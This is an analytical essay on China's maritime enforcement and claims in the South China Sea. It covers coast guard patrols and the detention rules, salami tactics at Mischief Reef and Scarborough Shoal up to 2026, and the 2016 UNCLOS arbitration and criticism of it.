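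Regular "rights defence" patrols began at about the same time. China Marine Surveillance tried them in the East China Sea in June 2006, extended them to the Yellow Sea and the northern South China Sea in February 2007, and added the southern South China Sea nine months later. The patrols then officially covered all 3 million square kilometres, but the director of the South China Sea branch admitted in 2009 that 11 ships and three helicopters could not fully cover the centre and south of that sea. The patrols carried no visible guns. Their crews collected information and read out China's position over the radio to any foreign vessel they thought was infringing China's rights.

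Chinese officials believed that these patrols had legal value. The force's party secretary, Sun Shuxian, argued in 2008 that a claim to disputed water meant nothing without effective administration or actual control. Chubb traces this belief partly to a gap in the treaty. Under Article 77, rights over the continental shelf do not depend on occupation, but the part of UNCLOS on the EEZ has no such provision. The belief could motivate patrols even if it was mistaken, and the inference behind it is weak because an EEZ depends on distance from the coast, not on who patrols it. In a 2002 case between Indonesia and Malaysia, the International Court of Justice also held that it would disregard acts that a state performs after a dispute has arisen in order to improve its legal position.

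In 2008 the force also disrupted Vietnamese surveys gathering geological data on the country's continental shelf. Vietnam needed the data because UNCLOS required states to substantiate any claim beyond 200 miles by May 2009. China relied on its own 1996 and 1998 legislation to stop the surveys. Vietnam therefore had to do research to meet the treaty's requirements in waters where China could argue that the same treaty allowed it to forbid research.

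China used economic pressure as well as ships. In 2007 its diplomats warned foreign oil companies working with Vietnam that they might face economic sanctions. BP and ConocoPhillips left a 2-billion-dollar project the following year, which reportedly cost BP 200 million dollars, and Chevron suspended work in another area. ExxonMobil, which received milder warnings from more junior officials, carried on. The withdrawals did not change Vietnam's rights under UNCLOS, but those rights lost practical effect because Vietnam had lost partners it needed to exploit them. The pressure came from China's market as well as its claims, so a state with a fleet but no such market might not have achieved this.

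### One coast guard and broader powers

In 2013 China merged four of its five maritime enforcement agencies, including China Marine Surveillance, into the China Coast Guard. In 2018 it began to move the new agency under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The Coast Guard Law, in force since 1 February 2021, combined the agency's policing, criminal investigation and defence duties. It allows officers to use weapons against foreigners who infringe China's sovereignty, sovereign rights or jurisdiction at sea. It applies in "waters under China's jurisdiction" but does not define their limits. If officers read the phrase to cover everything inside the nine-dash line, the law authorises force in waters where UNCLOS gives the Philippines or Vietnam an EEZ.

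The China Coast Guard's *Provisions on Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures of Coast Guard Agencies* (2024) set out procedures for using these powers in 281 articles, which cover matters such as inspections, evidence and hearings. Article 257 lets officers hold foreigners suspected of illegal entry or exit for up to 30 days, or 60 if the case is complicated, according to an unofficial translation described in the Manila Bulletin's *China allows coast guard to detain foreigners illegally entering into its waters*.

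Such a rule would be unremarkable near an undisputed Chinese port, but its legality under UNCLOS depends on where the coast guard applies it. A ship that sails into an EEZ beyond the 24-mile limit of immigration control has not entered the country, so there is no illegal entry to investigate. If the charge is illegal fishing, Article 73 of UNCLOS requires the coastal state to release the crew promptly once somebody posts a reasonable bond, and prohibits imprisonment as a penalty unless the states concerned have agreed to it. A Filipino fisherman who fears two months in a Chinese cell may stay away even if the coast guard never detains anyone under Article 257.

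### How much China patrols now

China's coast guard, navy and maritime militia are each the most numerous in the world, according to Erickson's *Glad to Provide New Foreword for Updated Modern Chinese Maritime Forces* (2026). The militia consists largely of fishing vessels that work for the state. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of a Washington think tank, tracks ships by satellite imagery and transponder signals. Its *All Together Now* counted an average of 241 militia vessels a day in disputed waters of the South China Sea in 2025, up from 232 in 2024.

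AMTI measures China's coast guard presence in ship-days, with one ship-day being one vessel at one place on one day. AMTI's *China Coast Guard Patrols in 2024* counted 1,652 ship-days at six disputed locations in 2023 and 1,939 in 2024. AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize* reported a total of 2,183 for 2025, but the increase was very uneven.

| Location | Ship-days in 2024 | Ship-days in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
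| Scarborough Shoal | 516 | 1,099 |
| Sabina Shoal | 139 | 405 |
| Luconia Shoals | 364 | 257 |
| South-western edge of the nine-dash line | 351 | 240 |
| Second Thomas Shoal | 288 | 131 |
| Thitu Island | 281 | 51 |
| Total | 1,939 | 2,183 |

These are minimum figures, because crews sometimes switch off their transponders. They suggest that even the largest coast guard has to choose where to patrol, since China concentrated on two shoals that the Philippines contests and reduced its presence at the other four locations. The trend continued in 2026. AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) counted 933 ship-days at Scarborough Shoal in the first six months of the year.

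### Why a state sends police instead of a navy

When a state writes a disputed claim into domestic law, its officers have a duty to enforce it. After the 1998 law, Chinese agencies began to describe foreign activities in the disputed areas as illegal, and the yearbook entry on the Triton operation records that the crews handled the matter "according to the law". Officers with this mandate do not need a new political decision for every encounter. Kardon adds that officials know nobody will fault them for protecting maritime rights too eagerly.

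Repetition then makes the claim look like ordinary administration. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols Huangyan Dao territorial sea, surrounding waters* (2025) carried a coast guard statement of 31 December about Huangyan Dao, the Chinese name for Scarborough Shoal. The coast guard said it had intensified its patrols since the start of the month and was regulating ships in accordance with the law. It issued nearly the same statement on 31 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols Huangyan Dao* (2026), and again at the end of August. It has used this wording in new areas too. Global Times' *CCG conducts routine law-enforcement patrols east of China's Taiwan island* (2026) reported patrols in late October that the spokesperson described as routine. Another government has little reason to risk a clash over any single patrol, but if it challenges none of them, its own fishermen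 and companies will start to plan around them.

Coast guards also let a state use force without starting a fight between navies. Most Chinese coast guard ships rely on water cannon, sirens and their own size, although some carry 76-millimetre guns. Asanasak argues in *The Influence Of The Chinese Coast Guard On The UNCLOS* that the law favours using coast guards rather than navies. In *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), a tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force when its naval patrol boats ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters. Asanasak thinks judges presume less danger from a civilian ship and would more readily accept the same conduct as policing. Defence treaties also have a threshold. The one between the Philippines and the United States covers an "armed attack", and Manila has not invoked it over water cannon or collisions, even when collisions injured Filipino troops.

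This advantage depends on the coast guard looking like a police force, and China has made its own look less like one. Its navy has often waited over the horizon during coast guard operations. In the exercise Justice Mission 2025, coast guard and naval vessels worked together to an unprecedented degree, according to Janes' *Justice Mission 2025 sheds further light on China's maritime playbook* (2026). Neighbours have also responded by expanding their own coast guards. Asanasak cites figures showing that between 2010 and 2016 Vietnam increased its coast guard tonnage by 73 per cent and the Philippines by 100 per cent. If both sides can send coast guards, it is less obvious whose patrols are routine.

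In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kardon (2023) describes enforcing domestic law in disputed zones as China's practical method for changing maritime rules, but finds that it works mainly in East Asia.

### Beijing's account

China's government says that its coast guard enforces Chinese law in Chinese waters and that foreign ships are the ones infringing rights. *Coast Guard curbs foreign infringements* (Li, 2026) reports figures that the coast guard's director-general, Zhang Jianming, gave to mark the fifth anniversary of the 2021 law. He said the force had sent out vessels about 550,000 times in five years to protect maritime rights, or roughly 300 times a day. In 2025 it had patrolled on 357 days around the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. Officials also said the coast guard had seized about 19 tonnes of drugs and had rescued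 17 Filipino sailors near Scarborough Shoal in January 2026.

The government defends the detention rule in similar terms. Its foreign ministry said in May 2024 that the rule was meant to standardise procedures and that people who had done nothing illicit had "no need for concern" (Daily Express, 2024). Li and Sun (2024), in *China Coast Guard Procedures fully legitimate*, call such legislation a necessary part of a sound maritime order.

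Some of this is fair, since every coastal state needs enforcement procedures and a published rule is better than none. China's rivals also enforce their claims, and in the Triton incident Vietnam's armed ships were the first to block another country's vessel. Where the boundary is settled, China's coast guard behaves much as Beijing describes. In November 2026 it finished its 31st joint patrol with Vietnam in the Gulf of Tonkin, along a line both governments accept, according to Xinhua's *China, Vietnam coast guards complete joint patrol in Beibu Gulf* (2026).

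In disputed waters, though, enforcement is lawful only if the waters are China's to police. The argument assumes this, but China would have to prove it, and a Chinese statute cannot settle the question against Vietnam or the Philippines. The 2016 award rejected much of China's claim. Even where two EEZ claims overlap, Article 74 of UNCLOS requires both states to make every effort not to jeopardise or hamper a final agreement, and ramming the other side's ships is hard to reconcile with that duty. *Turning the tide* (Dutton, 2026) suggests that China's campaign to shape maritime law can succeed only if other countries could apply its rules too. China would have to accept, for instance, that Vietnam may detain Chinese fishermen for 60 days in any waters Vietnam claims.

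### Did the treaty cause the build-up?

Chubb argues that the timing of China's policy fits his explanation better than the alternative, that China acted because it had grown rich and strong. China's economy had grown by about 10 per cent a year through the 1980s and 1990s, its navy had focused on waters farther from shore since 1985, and it had needed imported energy since 1993. Yet Chubb finds no coordinated effort by China to enforce its claims over water against its neighbours until after it ratified UNCLOS. The content of the new policy also fits his explanation. The changes of 2007 and 2008 concerned oil, surveys and jurisdiction over water, which UNCLOS regulates, rather than control of the islands, the original dispute.

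The timing argument rules out only a simple version of the rival view. A country that grows quickly from a low base may still need many years to afford 13 long-range patrol ships, and so would build them around the time China did. Kardon's 2015 paper has evidence for both views. Kardon found that most Chinese maritime law appeared as the country prepared to ratify UNCLOS, but also that China claimed and exercised rights in step with its growing capacity to use the waters concerned. Between 2012 and 2015, when the treaty had given China nothing new, the coast guard fleet grew by another 25 per cent.

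The experience of other countries is also evidence against treating the treaty as the main cause. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines joined the same convention and received the same kinds of rights, but none built anything on China's scale. A state could also claim an EEZ without joining, as the United States did in 1983. Chubb accepts that 200-mile zones might have spread without the treaty, in which case it sped up a process that would otherwise have taken much longer. He also accepts that China's naval strength and Vietnam's growing economic dependence on China made it safer for China to use force in 2007.

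Chubb's sources are also biased, because an agency that wants ships has an incentive to tell the cabinet that a new treaty requires them. The frequent references to UNCLOS in Chinese documents may therefore partly reflect competition for budgets. Even then, the treaty would have mattered, because it gave the agencies an argument that won them money. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Chubb's title. UNCLOS shaped what China's agencies set out to police and probably when they began, while China's wealth and power determined how many ships they could send and how forcefully they could press its claims.

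## Creating physical facts at sea

Patrols affect other countries' crews only while the patrol ships are there. For a more lasting gain, a state can occupy a reef, anchor equipment on it or build on it. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, a limited gain that a state takes without consent and that others must then either accept or act to reverse.

Coercion by threat works only if the opponent hands over something it still holds, usually in public, whereas a fait accompli succeeds if the opponent does nothing. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and that states used this method far more than coercion. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises his later book, which finds that before 1945 states often started a war and then occupied large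 territories, while now they more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid war. Altman's data cover land, so they do not measure how often states take control of fishing grounds or sea lanes.

The places that states seize are often nearly worthless. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the value of the land explains few seizures since 1945. They suspect that officers often seize territory because being seen to do so helps their careers.

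A state can also take what it wants in many small steps. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the tactic as a series of limited faits accomplis through which a state expands while avoiding a major war. Maass traces the term at least to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have made his rivals cut their own party away like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the idea with a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no step is clearly worse than the one before. According to Maass, the tactic appeals most to governments when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more.

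### A right worth 100

Suppose that access to a fishing ground is worth 100 to the states that hold the right to it, and that the expense, ship damage and risk of each confrontation to defend it total 15. Assume for now that the holders act together and that a confrontation always restores what the rival has taken. If the rival takes the whole right at once, the holders gain 100 − 15 = 85 by resisting, so they resist. If the rival takes it in ten steps of 10, resisting any single step yields 10 − 15 = −5, so they let it pass. If they decide each step this way, they lose the whole right after ten steps.

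Resisting every step would not help, because the holders would lose 150 over ten confrontations, more than the right is worth. Resistance is worthwhile only if it changes what the rival does next. Let *p* be the chance that one confrontation makes the rival abandon all the remaining steps, and assume that the holders give up if it does not. If they resist the first step, they keep 10 for certain and the other 90 with probability *p*. This is worthwhile if 10 + 90*p* is greater than 15, so *p* needs to be only a little over one in 18. The value of *p* they need rises with every step they let pass, because less is left to protect.

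| Step at which the holders first resist | Value of the steps still to come | Chance of stopping the rival that they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | More than 6% |
| 5 | 50 | More than 10% |
| 8 | 20 | More than 25% |
| 9 | 10 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 0 | Resistance never pays |

Reputation can have the same effect as linking the steps. If giving way encourages rivals elsewhere, and the holders expect to lose more than 5 each time as a result, they should resist even an isolated step of 10. But the rival may also worry about its reputation and fight harder over a reef than the reef is worth, which raises the holders' losses from a confrontation above 15.

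This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the holders act together. If ten states share the right equally, each loses only 10 even when the rival takes all of it at once. None would give up 15 to resist alone, although together they could save the whole right by giving up 1.5 each. The parties to UNCLOS hold their navigation rights in much this way, so a rival that can keep the others from cooperating may not need to take small steps.

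One way to link the steps is a tripwire, a small force placed so that the rival cannot advance without attacking it. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman says tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis and warns that a clear statement of policy is "no panacea". He adds that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

### Mischief Reef

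Mischief Reef is in the Spratly Islands, less than 200 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. In 1995 Chinese forces built small huts on stilts there, which China described as shelters for fishermen, according to AP's *The Philippines protests China’s floating ‘structure’ on the disputed South China Sea* (2026). The Philippines protested strongly but did not remove them. China added larger concrete buildings in 1998 and 1999, and in 2015 its dredgers created more than 5 square kilometres of new land on the reef. The reef now has a runway, hangars, radar and missile capabilities, according to Jay Tarriela, a spokesman for the Philippine Coast Guard, cited in The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026). China has built seven such artificial islands in the Spratlys, three of them with military-grade runways.

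In the numerical example a confrontation always meant a loss of 15, but at Mischief Reef each round of building increased the loss that reversing it would involve. In 1995 a small landing party could have pulled down the huts, at the risk of a clash with Chinese ships. Removing the base today would require attacking Chinese forces. Waiting therefore hurt the Philippines even more than the table shows.

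China may not have been planning a base when it built the huts in 1995. Twenty years passed before the dredging, and later leaders with more money and ships may have made use of a foothold they inherited. A government that sees the first hut go up cannot tell whether it is part of a plan for a base, and the builders may not know either.

The Philippines responded in 1999 by deliberately running an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and it has kept troops on board ever since. The troops could not defeat a Chinese fleet, but China cannot take the shoal without removing them. China has obstructed the missions that supply them, and a Filipino sailor lost a finger during one in June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *A decade after historic ruling, Philippine fishermen say driven away*.

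### Scarborough Shoal from 2012 to 2026

Scarborough Shoal is a triangular reef about 124 nautical miles off the Philippine island of Luzon. It encloses a lagoon with a single entrance, and a few of its rocks stay above water at high tide. China, which calls it Huangyan Dao, and the Philippines, which calls it Bajo de Masinloc, both claim it. In April 2012, Philippine forces tried to detain the crews of eight Chinese fishing boats there for alleged poaching, and Chinese patrol ships intervened. After a standoff lasting weeks, the Philippine vessels withdrew and the Chinese ones stayed. Since then, according to The Maritime Executive, Filipino fishermen's access to the reef and lagoon has varied with the China Coast Guard's policy.

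China's coast guard has occasionally closed the lagoon with a line of floats across the entrance. Philippine divers cut one such barrier in September 2023, according to WPS Dispatch. Another appeared in 2026, and China later removed it after Philippine protests. Steps like these are easy to take and reverse. The victim has no reason to accept one if it would lose more by accepting it than by confronting it, and it loses little by sending a team of divers.

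China also used its control to administer the shoal. On 10 November 2024 it announced territorial-sea baselines around the shoal, as Global Times' *A fantasy of occupation* records. The lawyers Pham Ngoc Minh Trang and Tran Le Duy, writing in Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant*, see these baselines as a tacit concession to the 2016 award. In the Paracels China had enclosed a whole group of islands, but here it drew lines around the one shoal, which is closer to what the award allows. In September 2025 China approved a national nature reserve of about 35 square kilometres there.

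New objects began to appear the following month, starting with two buoys. By 11 June 2026 the Philippines had reported eight buoys, antennas and other structures since October. A floating platform, 6 metres by 6 metres, caused the most alarm. Interaksyon's *Philippines says floating platform removed from Scarborough Shoal* (2026) describes it as a deck of wooden planks surrounded by floats. The Philippine Coast Guard's account, in Daily Tribune's *Chinese floating structure moved inside Bajo de Masinloc, says PCG* (2026), begins with a satellite image of 25 May. On 30 May the crew of a patrol flight saw six people on the platform and a new antenna on a rock near the entrance, and a Chinese fighter jet intercepted the aircraft. The next day observers saw the platform moving into the lagoon with two boats. AMTI, by contrast, places the platform in the lagoon from the start.

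The Philippines announced a formal protest on 9 June, and by 17 June the platform was gone. Chinese officials had called it a "temporary research facility", so its removal does not prove that the protest worked. AMTI reported in July that other floating objects remained, but that China had not built a permanent structure or reclaimed any land.

On 23 and 24 July, according to *Chinese ships seen near PH fuel distribution to fishermen at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), the China Coast Guard fired water cannon at Philippine government vessels sent to supply fishermen with fuel. The following week, the Philippines deposited a chart with the United Nations showing its baselines and territorial sea around the shoal, according to MarineLink's *China Refuses Philippine "Baselines" Around Disputed Scarborough Shoal* (2026). China rejected the chart on 31 July in a statement carried by Global Times' *China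 firmly rejects and never accepts Philippines’ delimitation of so-called ‘baselines’*.

A day later China published 16 articles of rules for the nature reserve. Xinhua's *China issues management rules for Huangyan Dao National Nature Reserve* (2026) reports that they ban entry except for conservation and management or where other laws allow it, forbid unapproved fishing and set up routine patrols. The China Coast Guard and three other bodies issued the rules. On 4 August the Philippines demanded that China withdraw new measures tightening patrols around the shoal.

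Global Times' *Ministry of Natural Resources conducts multidisciplinary geological survey in China’s Huangyan Dao* reports that a Chinese ship surveyed the seabed around the shoal from 11 August to 8 September and took samples of rock, sediment and marine life. The Philippines had issued no permit. In *Drilling-capable Chinese ship spends 25 days in Philippine EEZ* (2026), Tarriela said the ship could drill into the seabed and had spent three weeks within 12 nautical miles of the shoal.

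On 27 October, however, Chinese ships did not interfere while Philippine vessels again handed out fuel, this time to between 40 and 50 Filipino boats already fishing in the area. On 29 November China announced, in Xinhua's *China conducts military, law-enforcement patrols around Huangyan Dao* (2026), naval, air and coast guard patrols around the shoal. The Philippine military disputed this in Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026), saying it had seen Chinese vessels near the shoal that day but no combat patrol or coordinated activity. On 3 December China's environment ministry published a survey that counted 227 species of reef fish in the reserve over three years. The survey credited the reserve with "notable conservation results", in the words of Global Times' *227 reef-associated fish species recorded around China’s Huangyan Dao over three years*.

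| Subject | China | Philippines | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | China has "continuously, peacefully and effectively exercised sovereignty" over the shoal | The shoal "is and will always be an integral part of Philippine territory" | Global Times; Interaksyon |
| Floating platform | Research at the shoal is "fully within China's sovereign rights" | "We have heard this before", at Mischief Reef in 1995 | The Maritime Executive |
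| Nature reserve | The rules are "a key step" in protecting the ecosystem | The reserve is a "clear pretext for occupation" | Xinhua; The Straits Times |
| Patrols of 29 November 2026 | They serve to enhance "control and management" of the waters and airspace | The announcement projects "an illusion of presence, authority, and effective control" | Xinhua; Daily Tribune |

### What occupation and building can do in law

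Article 60 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state the exclusive right to build artificial islands in its EEZ or to authorise others to build them. Such an island has no territorial sea and does not affect any state's maritime boundaries, so a state gains no waters by building on a submerged reef. The 2016 tribunal found that Mischief Reef was naturally under water at high tide and lay in the Philippine EEZ. China therefore had no right to build there without Philippine consent, and the base gives it no claim to the surrounding sea.

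Scarborough Shoal is a harder case because of its rocks. Whichever state owns them has a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, where it may do research and put up structures. The tribunal did not decide who owns the rocks, because UNCLOS does not settle title to land. The Chinese side is right that an EEZ does not give a state title to the rocks within it, though Philippine officials often stress that the shoal lies in theirs. In Global Times' *China's new report lays bare invalidity in Manila's S. China Sea claims* (2026), Chen Xidi, a lead author of a Chinese government study, compares the Philippine argument to claiming someone's cup because it stands on your table.

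But the same principle limits China. Even undisputed ownership of the rocks would give it only 12 miles of territorial sea, and AMTI found the Chinese coast guard patrolling a perimeter about 30 miles from the shoal. AMTI's *Holding the Line* earlier tracked Chinese ships moving to intercept Philippine ships in the 70 miles to the east. Chinese vessels may sail in those waters like anyone else's, but owning the shoal would not entitle them to turn Philippine vessels away. The tribunal also held that China had unlawfully prevented Filipinos from fishing at the shoal itself, a finding that did not depend on who owns it.

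China's recent activity is also weak evidence of ownership. Judges deciding who has title to a disputed place look mainly at how each state exercised authority there before the dispute crystallised, meaning before the two sides had taken clearly opposed positions. They discount later acts, as in the 2002 case between Indonesia and Malaysia, unless these are a normal continuation of earlier ones. According to the Chinese study, the Philippines made no claim to the shoal before 1997. If the dispute crystallised then, or even as late as 2012, the baselines, the reserve and the platform came too late to help China much, and the chart of July 2026 came too late to help the Philippines much. Because acts that continue earlier practice can still count, both governments have a reason to present whatever they do at the shoal as routine.

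### What they do in practice

A state in physical control can keep others out without winning the legal argument. Two fishermen from the coastal town of Masinloc told The Straits Times that one had not been to the shoal since 2022 and the other since 2024. One of them, Henrilito Empoc, had seen Chinese crews fire water cannon at Filipino boats and cut their anchor lines, and now drives a motorised tricycle taxi to add to his income. Their accounts may not represent the whole fleet, and the boats that queued for fuel in October show that some Filipinos still fish there. BusinessWorld's *Chinese ships harassed fishing boat near Scarborough Shoal* reports that the Philippine government offers fishermen fuel subsidies, food and equipment to keep them in disputed waters, where they once exercised their right to fish at their own expense.

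Control also shifts the burden of escalation. Before 2012 China would have had to push Philippine ships out of the shoal, whereas now the Philippines has to push its way in. In the first half of 2026, according to AMTI, Philippine government vessels spent little more than a quarter as much time around the shoal as China Coast Guard ships did, and the two sides came into contact on 112 days. To remove a platform from the lagoon, a Philippine crew would have had to get past those ships, and China could have blamed the crew for starting any fight that followed. The language has also shifted. In January 2026 Wei Guo, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, accused the Philippines of trying "to change the status quo". After more than 13 years of control, China can use that phrase for the arrangement it imposed in 2012. SCSPI, a Chinese think tank, similarly describes the growth in patrols as "enhanced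 administrative control rather than militarization", which assumes that the shoal is China's to administer.

The Philippines has tried to avoid repeating its experience at Mischief Reef. General Romeo Brawner, the head of its armed forces, said in June that the country would not again let a small structure grow into an artificial island. He was treating a 36-square-metre raft as a possible first step towards a base, and linking the steps in this way is what makes early resistance worthwhile in the numerical example. The United States has repeatedly warned that its duty to defend the Philippines extends to disputed waters. These warnings may be why China has not yet built anything permanent at the shoal, but China may also see little need to build while its ships control access.

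Finally, people get used to a foreign presence, even when they object to it. In the first week of January 2026 the Philippine navy counted 41 Chinese vessels at four disputed features, including two warships, three coast guard ships and three militia boats at Scarborough Shoal. Its spokesman, Roy Vincent Trinidad, condemned China's treatment of Filipino fishermen and said he expected Chinese activity to increase. He also said the ships were "still within the normal numbers that we track".

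## Claiming a new reading of an unchanged text

On 17 June 2026 China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, defended the country's floating platform at Scarborough Shoal as part of a programme of "comprehensive research" in the South China Sea, according to the Centre for International Law's *SCS News No.153* (2026). The Philippines replied that only it could build structures or do research at the shoal. Neither government asked for any change to UNCLOS.

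Lin made an interpretive claim, which is a state's assertion that the existing text, or law outside it, already permits what the state does. Such claims take four main forms. A government can give a vague term the meaning that suits it. It can invoke law outside the treaty, such as custom or rights that predate it. It can deny that a tribunal has authority over the question and keep acting on its own interpretation. Or it can describe an act differently so that a different rule applies, as Lin did.

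Redescribing an act can weaken a state's other claims. Under Article 241 of UNCLOS, research cannot be the legal basis for a claim to any part of the marine environment. China's insistence that the platform was for research therefore makes it harder for China to use the platform to show that the surrounding water is Chinese.

### Good faith and pretext

The Vienna Convention requires states to interpret treaties in good faith. Self-interest alone does not breach that duty, because every government reads treaties with its own interests in mind. Inconsistency is better evidence of a pretext. China maintains that even the few rocks on Scarborough Shoal generate an EEZ, as Nguyen and Oude Elferink explain. Yet in 2009 it told the United Nations that Okinotorishima, a Japanese outcrop in the Pacific that barely rises above high tide, was a rock and had no EEZ. A reading is also suspect if a government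 adopts it only when it becomes useful, as critics said of the Reagan administration's 1985 reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or if the government never states its claim precisely enough for anyone to test.

None of these signs is conclusive. Negotiators often leave a term vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, so there may be no settled meaning for a later reading to depart from. Governments sometimes change their minds for honest reasons, and officials tend to believe their own side's arguments. A state may refuse to go to court over a claim it sincerely holds, because the treaty lets it opt out or because it expects to lose.

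### What China claims inside the nine-dash line

China has never explained exactly which rights it claims inside the nine-dash line. Its 1998 law reserved "historic rights" without defining them. In 2009 it sent the United Nations a map of the line with a note claiming jurisdiction over "relevant waters" without mentioning historic rights. Nguyen and Oude Elferink find that China expressly relied on such rights only in a statement of 12 July 2016, the day of the award, and that the statement did not specify what the rights were or where they applied.

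In *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016), the tribunal therefore had to infer the claim from China's conduct. In June 2012 a Chinese state oil company had offered foreign partners exploration blocks at the western edge of the line. Part of at least one block lay more than 200 nautical miles from any feature that China claims, and beyond any continental shelf it could have. UNCLOS could not have given China rights to oil there, so China had to be relying on some other basis for its claim. According to a Philippine record, a Chinese diplomat had also objected to Philippine oil contracts because they were "deep within China's 9-dash line".

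China had repeatedly promised to respect freedom of navigation and overflight in the South China Sea, freedoms that a state does not owe other countries in its territorial sea. The tribunal concluded that China claimed the fish and minerals inside the line but not sovereignty over the water.

### China's objections to the tribunal

China refused to take part in the case but set out its objections in a position paper in December 2014. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which UNCLOS does not cover. The tribunal replied that it could decide what zones a feature generates without deciding who owns it. China also argued that the two countries had agreed to settle their disputes by negotiation, partly through a 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The tribunal found that the declaration was a political document that did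 not exclude other means of settlement.

China's remaining objections relied on the optional exceptions in Article 298, all of which it had invoked in 2006. One covers disputes over "historic bays or titles". The Philippines argued that this exception applied only to boundary disputes, but the tribunal disagreed after comparing the English text with the Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish ones. It still found that it had jurisdiction, because it read "historic title" as sovereignty over an area of sea and concluded, partly from China's assurances to foreign shipping, that China was claiming something less.

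Something similar happened with the exemption for military activities. China had said at the highest level that it would not militarise the Spratlys, and the tribunal declined to treat its island-building as military when China denied that it was. But the tribunal refused to rule on the standoff between Philippine marines and Chinese ships at Second Thomas Shoal, because it considered the standoff plainly military.

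The exemption for sea boundaries posed the greatest difficulty. The tribunal reasoned that a dispute over whether a state has a zone at all is different from a dispute over where two zones meet. But if China had an EEZ that overlapped with the Philippine one, the tribunal could not determine whose fish or oil was at stake without a boundary, which it had no power to draw. It could therefore uphold many of the Philippine complaints only if China had no possible EEZ in the area, so its jurisdiction depended partly on the legal status of some very small islands.

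### Historic rights, rocks and fishing

On the substance, the tribunal asked whether UNCLOS leaves room for older rights to resources in another state's EEZ. Articles 10 and 15 expressly preserve historic bays and titles, but no article preserves historic rights to fish or oil. During the negotiations, some states wanted to keep historic fishing rights in the new zones but obtained only limited access to the part of the allowable catch that the coastal state cannot take itself. The tribunal concluded that UNCLOS had extinguished any historic rights that conflicted with its zones. The Philippines added that China had argued for exclusive coastal rights during the negotiations and had sought no exception for claims like its own.

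The tribunal also found that China had never held such rights. Before UNCLOS, the waters beyond the territorial sea were high seas, where Chinese crews, like everyone else, were free to fish. The tribunal saw no evidence that China had ever kept others out. Other governments would have had no reason to protest against such fishing, so their silence could not amount to consent. China did not acquire special rights after 1982 either, because its claim became clear only in 2009 and its neighbours then objected.

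Article 121(3) denies an EEZ and a continental shelf to "rocks which cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own". A small, isolated feature with only a 12-nautical-mile territorial sea gives its owner control over about 1,550 square kilometres of water, whereas an EEZ would give the owner rights over as much as 431,000. If all the disputed islands in the South China Sea were rocks, the high seas at its centre would be more than 750 nautical miles long, by Nguyen and Oude Elferink's measurement. If the islands qualified for EEZs, whoever owned them could claim most of that area.

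Oral calls the phrase "famously vague" in *"Rocks" or "Islands"?* and says that no international tribunal had examined it in detail before. Under the tribunal's test, as summarized by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a feature must have the objective capacity, in its natural condition, to support either a stable community or an economy that neither depends on outside resources nor merely extracts what is there. Garrisons in the Spratlys live on supplies from outside, so their presence did not show that the features met this test. The tribunal looked at earlier history and found fishermen who stayed temporarily and Japanese companies that had mined guano in the 1920s and 1930s. It held that none of the Spratlys could support an EEZ, not even Itu Aba, the largest natural one. AMTI reported that the breadth of the ruling surprised many observers.

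The tribunal treated fishing at Scarborough Shoal differently because the shoal's rocks have a territorial sea. A coastal state's sovereignty there is subject to other rules of international law, which protect the long-standing rights of foreign fishermen. Filipinos had fished at the shoal for generations, so China broke the law when it shut them out after May 2012. The tribunal said it would reach the same conclusion if the Philippines shut out Chinese fishermen. Traditional fishing rights can therefore survive close to another state's rocks while the EEZ farther out extinguishes them. The tribunal attributed this seemingly odd result to the way states created the EEZ.

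The award rejected China's claims to fish and oil beyond the limits in UNCLOS, but it did not decide who has sovereignty over any land, and it drew no boundary. China may still own the rocks at Scarborough Shoal and the Spratly features that naturally stand above high tide, each of which has a territorial sea. Those Spratly features include four of the seven on which China has built islands.

### Criticism of the award

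Some of the most careful criticism comes from lawyers who agree with the result. Nguyen and Oude Elferink point out that Article 311, on which the tribunal relied, concerns the relationship between UNCLOS and other agreements, whereas historic rights arise under custom. Article 293, which the tribunal also used, only determines what law a court may apply. The tribunal therefore needed to explain which prevails when a treaty conflicts with custom. One usual presumption is that a later rule displaces an earlier one, which favours UNCLOS. Another is that a special rule displaces a general one, which favours historic rights if they are special, as some scholars believe. These gaps in the reasoning do not affect the tribunal's separate finding that China had never had exclusive rights in these waters.

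ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, argued in 2020 that historic rights survive as custom alongside UNCLOS. It relied on the treaty's preamble, which leaves "matters not regulated by this Convention" to general international law, and counted almost 70 provisions that refer to other instruments. The preamble is weak support, since UNCLOS regulates fish and minerals in the EEZ at length.

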